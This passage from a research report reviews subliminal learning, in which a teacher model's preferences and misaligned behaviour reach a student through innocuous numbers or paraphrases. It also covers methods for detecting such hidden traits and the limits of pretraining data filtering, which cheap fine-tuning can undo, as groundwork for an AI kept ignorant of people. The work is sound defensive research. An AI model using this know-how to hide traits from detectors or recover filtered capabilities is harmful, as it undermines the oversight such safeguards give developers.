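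If the hypothesis is right, these experiments give little support to the idea that a model could infer human psychology from physics data. The models' training data had already described the cities at length. The functions are a slightly harder case, since GPT-3.5 could recover even ones such as *x* + 883, which were probably rare in its training data, but it had already learned addition and the number. The corresponding risk for a domain-restricted AI is that it might combine concepts it learned for other reasons, such as goals, memory and error, into a rough idea of a person.

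The experiments are much more worrying for builders who remove facts about people from a model already trained on human writing. Such a model still has the concepts and may need only a few hints to connect them.

A learning system may also make the wrong connection. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) and concluded that the same mechanism produces both their correct and their false inferences. A model that has learned two facts together tends to associate them, even if they are unrelated. A domain-restricted AI could therefore form confident but mistaken beliefs about the people behind its data. This might make it worse at deceiving them, but it would also make it harder to predict.

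### A love of owls in a list of numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model by training on outputs that don't mention the trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that was badly formatted or referred to the trait, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

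Cloud and colleagues also found that teacher models trained to behave badly could pass this behavior on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

The effect usually requires the teacher and the student to start as copies of the same model. A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. The numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls depends on *a* alone. Raising the teacher's *a* to 1.2 strengthens its preference for owls, but also changes the sum that determines its numbers from 2 to 2.2.

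The student still has both weights at 1 and trains only to match the teacher's total. Ordinary training adjusts *a* and *b* equally, because they affect the total equally, and stops when each is 1.1. The student's fondness for owls therefore rises half as much as the teacher's did, although its training data contained only totals. If a different model's fondness for owls depended only on a third weight that had no effect on the total, the same training would leave that fondness unchanged.

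Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it as follows. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. For a simple case, let δ be the change that turned the base model into the teacher, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*δ, and the product of that step with δ is

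δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the student had started from different weights, the second *J* would be a different matrix, and the product could have either sign.

The student in these experiments already had information about owls, and training only changed how much it favoured them. It copied part of the teacher's change in weights because the two started with the same weights. It did not infer anything about the teacher, whereas an eavesdropper infers a key.

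People don't share weights with an AI, so this mechanism can't carry their traits into a model through their measurements. It could matter if the builders of a domain-restricted AI used another model to write its training data, though they could mostly avoid the problem by choosing a model with different origins. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer between different models as mixed. In one study that found such transfer, the filtered text still contained some associations with the trait, so the student model may have learned from the text's meaning.

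### The same sentence in other words

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers, which are an odd choice of training material. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, both with and without instructions to love a particular animal. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases of each kind and asked the copies about their favourite animals.

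For two animals, they also used sentences that insulted the animal, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table gives the rise in preference, in percentage points, compared with a student whose teacher had no favourite:

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
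| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

A student model could learn to prefer dolphins from a thousand insults to dolphins if a teacher model that preferred dolphins had reworded them. Mentioning dolphins wasn't enough to produce this effect. When a teacher with no preference reworded the same insults, its student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could easily be chance.

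The effect was large for only two of the five animals, and the test covered just one model and one kind of trait. Another model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed the filter, but no person checked whether they kept the original meaning. Small differences in meaning may have remained.

### How robust is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. Their paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributes the effect to *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of added ones. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, weaker when it was smaller or larger, and absent when they trained all of the model's weights.

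The effect also depended on the opening instructions the student saw. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. When Nief and colleagues switched off the trained additions at the word "Qwen", the model's name in those instructions, most of the effect went away.

These results don't contradict Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which covers one small step and doesn't establish how large the change will be or whether it will show up in a model's answers. They suggest that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. It's less clear whether the effect is an "artifact" in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found it reliably. Nief and colleagues couldn't check because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

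Researchers may also sometimes fail to find the effect because they look only for the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students of teachers with 30 different favourite colours, animals or cities, and measured how much more likely each of the 30 possible answers became. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

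The result still points to transmission, because the teacher's own trait came first in almost 25% of cases. With 30 candidates, chance alone would put it first only about 3% of the time. The other gains were not random either, and tended to go to similar colours, related animals or cities in the same region. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, but Zhao and Zhong found this pattern in a version of it. Shifts in probability can be too small to change a model's usual answers.

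The pattern again depends on what the student model has already learned. What the model learns about emerald can carry over to green only if it already represents the two colors as similar.

### Finding a signal that has no visible content

A filter that looks for suspicious content can't catch a preference hidden in ordinary numbers. *Data attribution* instead looks for the training examples that most influenced a given behaviour. In its simplest form, it compares the direction in which training on an example would move the model's weights with the direction that would make the model more likely to answer, say, "dog". An example scores high if the two directions are similar, regardless of its content.

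*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three open models. The best one, EK-FAC, also corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. It worked well when the teacher model preferred dogs. Training the student on only the highest-scoring tenth of the *tokens* (the short pieces a model divides text into) gave it as strong a preference for dogs as training on all of them. When the preference was for elephants, the scores separated the data much less clearly, even on the same model.

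Removing whole lists of numbers was less reliable than removing tokens, probably because the signal is in a few tokens spread over many lists. On OLMo-3, the largest of the three models, sorting whole lists had almost no effect, except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences.

An older method usually did better at picking out tokens. It marks where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But someone has to train those other teachers first, which requires a good idea of what the hidden trait might be. Attribution has the same weakness, because someone has to choose which behaviour to trace.

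Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of a model on several datasets from one teacher and record how each copy's weights change. A skill such as coding should matter much more for some datasets than for others, while the teacher's trait should leave about the same mark in all of them. The method therefore looks for consistent changes, even small ones.

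Suppose that in three training runs the change due to the trait measures 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the change due to a skill measures 2, 5 and 8. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but its variance is 6, while the trait's is about 0.0067. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.8 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait now stands out. The real method does this for many directions at once and also accounts for changes that rise and fall together.

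Researchers can then exaggerate the change they have found and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests on a Qwen model, exaggerating the change revealed the model's hidden favourite animals, and removing it suppressed those preferences with almost no loss of ability.

The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait has nothing to do with the tasks. This assumption is reasonable for a love of owls learned from lists of numbers, but it would often fail for knowledge of people learned from scientific data. If recognising an operator's habits helps a model predict measurements, that knowledge is part of the skill, and the method would have no clear way to separate the two.

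## How well can knowledge be kept out of a trained model?

Builders who can't reliably find a piece of knowledge in a trained model can try to keep it out from the start by removing the subject from the training data, which is called *data filtering*. This has worked fairly well for medicine and for biology related to weapons, but those are narrow subjects, and the language models in the experiments were still trained on other text about people.

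### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. They were concerned with models that anyone can download and train further. A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo safeguards added to a finished model.

Their filter has two stages:

1. *Blocklist.* A language model read 15,231 papers on the subject and picked out specialised terms, of which 6,178 made the final list. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
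2. *Classifier.* A smaller model, trained on labelled examples, reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

In a test on varied documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier puts many of these back. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version added the classifier for a shorter final stage. The scores were as follows, where guessing would give 25% in the first two rows:

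| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Classifier in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they couldn't compare the answer options, but about ten points above chance when they could. Some of that difference may come from skill at spotting the most likely option. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers had already dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading the question itself.

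They also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly broke the other safeguards.

This resistance is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, since the papers and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. The cost of data would not help keep an AI ignorant of people, because writing about people is free and almost everywhere.

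Filtering also gave little protection once the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Given the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they could still read English and knew ordinary biology. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of such text, helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage in the prompt.

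### Removing single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it matters. A model can learn something from that one sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens to try to keep medicine out of their models while leaving biology in. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces each medical token. The first version keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens it reads.

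The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with medicine, and about as well in other subjects.

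Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, although one might expect a stronger learner to work around the gaps. But the effect is measured against an unfiltered model of the same size, so a larger filtered model can still learn more about the forbidden subject than a smaller one.

Maiwald and colleagues' results show that a larger model can learn more about viruses from proteins that aren't viral. They trained models on protein sequences, either including viral proteins or filtering them out, and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The score is a correlation, with 1 for a perfect ranking. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filtered model therefore gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered one, although the uncertainty is wide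 (13% to 60%).

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. When they deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text and makes the model worse at everything else.

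### Training against a subject

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and then uses some of them to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, so that the model becomes worse at predicting them.

They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also measured *loss*, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. For models with about a billion weights, the results were as follows:

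| Method | Tokens needed to catch up | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

DETER raised the number of tokens about twentyfold over document filtering, compared with threefold in the smallest models tested. It also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering did. But two million tokens is only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning they tried.

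The method works better for medical knowledge than it would for knowledge about people. Its purpose is to make a capability hard for users to recover, so it doesn't matter if traces of medical text remain in the weights. But a domain-restricted AI is supposed to contain as little information about people as possible. To train it against human writing, its builders would have to show it that writing, and every correction to its weights would depend on the text. The AI might even have to learn to recognise people in order to predict them badly.

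### Why people are harder to remove than viruses

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well on tendencies such as rudeness. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

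Knowledge of people is a broad area, which is encouraging for attempts to filter it out, but it comes from a large share of documents. Even a chemistry paper shows what its authors thought worth studying, how they argue, and which objections they expected. A token filter could blank out "the nurse" in a sentence about medicine, but it couldn't remove what an argument shows about people by blanking out particular words. Developers who wanted to keep knowledge of people out of a model would have to give up nearly all human writing.

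Developers already remove some data about people, but they do so to protect privacy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a model's pretraining data. The remaining text still shows how people think.

### Models that never read human writing

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models come closer to the proposal because they train only on amino acid sequences. Removing viral proteins barely affected the models' performance on other proteins, so a scientific model can lose knowledge of part of its field without getting much worse at the rest. But restoring the largest model's ability with viral proteins cost only $47 to $79 in computing.

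Even a protein database reflects human choices, since researchers sequence some organisms far more than others, often because of the diseases they cause. Maiwald and colleagues tested their models on proteins, but didn't test what the models had learned about the people who collected the data.

A model can also train without any real data. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens generated by small random programs. Each program had a few dozen connected values that changed at every step, and some of these values determined the next byte of output. Every training sequence came from a new program, so the model could only do well by working out how each program behaved from its output.

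They then gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages, without changing its weights. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte, which is no better than guessing. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 words of English, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It was still worse than ordinary language models, and predicting text is not the same as understanding the people who wrote it. But the result suggests that keeping people out of the training data might protect a system only until somebody gave it enough text.

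The model also made some errors that people make. When picking the larger of two numbers, it was right 97% of the time if one was half the other, but only 68% of the time if they differed by a fifteenth. Human judgements also get worse as numbers get closer. If an AI shares some human weaknesses simply because it learns from examples, it might be able to predict those weaknesses in people by studying itself, and no filter could prevent that.

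The model's training was also not entirely free of human influence, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings for their random programs according to how well the resulting models handled natural language. Their choices created a side channel from human language to the model. This channel is narrow, because choosing the best of *N* settings can convey at most log₂ *N* bits. For 1,000 settings, that is about 10 bits, far too few to describe a language or a person.

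It's much less clear that training of this kind could produce a capable scientist. Most of the related research uses artificial data only as a warm-up. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that patterns from cellular automata were a better warm-up for a language model than web text. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), however, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues found that music, artificial grammars and automata helped models predict text but didn't consistently improve their performance on language tests, and that extra real text helped more. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to chemistry, where it supplements training on molecules.

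### Which security practices could transfer?

People who evaluate chips state what an attacker must not learn, test for leaks, reduce the ones they find, and test again as attacks improve. Builders of a domain-restricted AI could do the same with its training data. Researchers have tried parts of this with medical and biological knowledge, but using it to keep an AI from forming models of humans is a proposal made in this report.

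The builders would first have to decide which facts about people the system must not be able to infer. "It knows nothing about people" is too vague to test. A testable requirement might be that the system is right at most 51% of the time when it predicts which of two faulty designs an engineer will approve. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing set of questions, and they acknowledge that real boundaries leave some cases unclear. A strict list would keep a scientific AI from learning whole subjects, including much of medicine and drug development. The test questions would also contain information about people, so the builders would have to test a copy of the system and delete it afterwards.

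They could then estimate the leakage with *probes*, small programs trained to recover a particular fact from the data or from a model's internal state. Suppose the data comes equally from 16 laboratories, so naming the source of a measurement takes 4 bits. If a probe always assigns the right laboratory a probability of one half, it has extracted 3 of the 4 bits. As with attacks on chips, this is only a minimum estimate of the leakage.

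A probe of a model's internal state can also suggest that the model has knowledge it lacks. Rathi and Radford found that a probe could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in their filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But probes had more trouble telling two branches of medicine apart, so they think the filtered models were mostly distinguishing familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a model that had never seen text about people might react to it only because it was unfamiliar.

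Removing everything a probe finds could also remove information the AI needs for its scientific work. For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, which makes a mountain laboratory easy to identify, but an AI studying boiling needs to know that. The builders would have to work out whether each clue came from nature or from the staff.

Another option is to supply less data or less precise data. With a hundredth of the data, a human habit would have to be ten times as strong for the AI to detect it. But the same applies to physical effects. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which was early evidence for general relativity. An AI that received the planet's positions rounded to whole degrees would have little chance of noticing the difference. Averaging many readings would hide habits such as preferring round numbers while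 losing less precision, but it would also hide rare events that could lead to a discovery.

Adding noise may protect less than it appears to. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy text. O'Brien and colleagues tested decoys by adding deliberately false documents about dangerous biology to the training data, much as engineers once ran extra teletypewriters to hide a signal. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden subject.

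Finally, the builders could repeat their tests with stronger learners. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, or models that learn from fewer examples, need more extensive filtering. Training a stronger model on the same data would be the most direct test, but it would cost more than the system being tested and might produce a model that has the knowledge the builders wanted to keep out.

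The builders could run a cheaper test by showing an ordinary language model samples of the data and asking what it can infer about whoever produced them. Like an attacker who has practised on an identical chip, this model would start with knowledge that the restricted system lacks, in this case a great deal about people. It would therefore probably overestimate what the restricted system could learn from the same samples, though it could miss patterns that appear only across the whole dataset. If it recognised human choices in most scientific data, builders who acted on its warnings might throw most of that data away.
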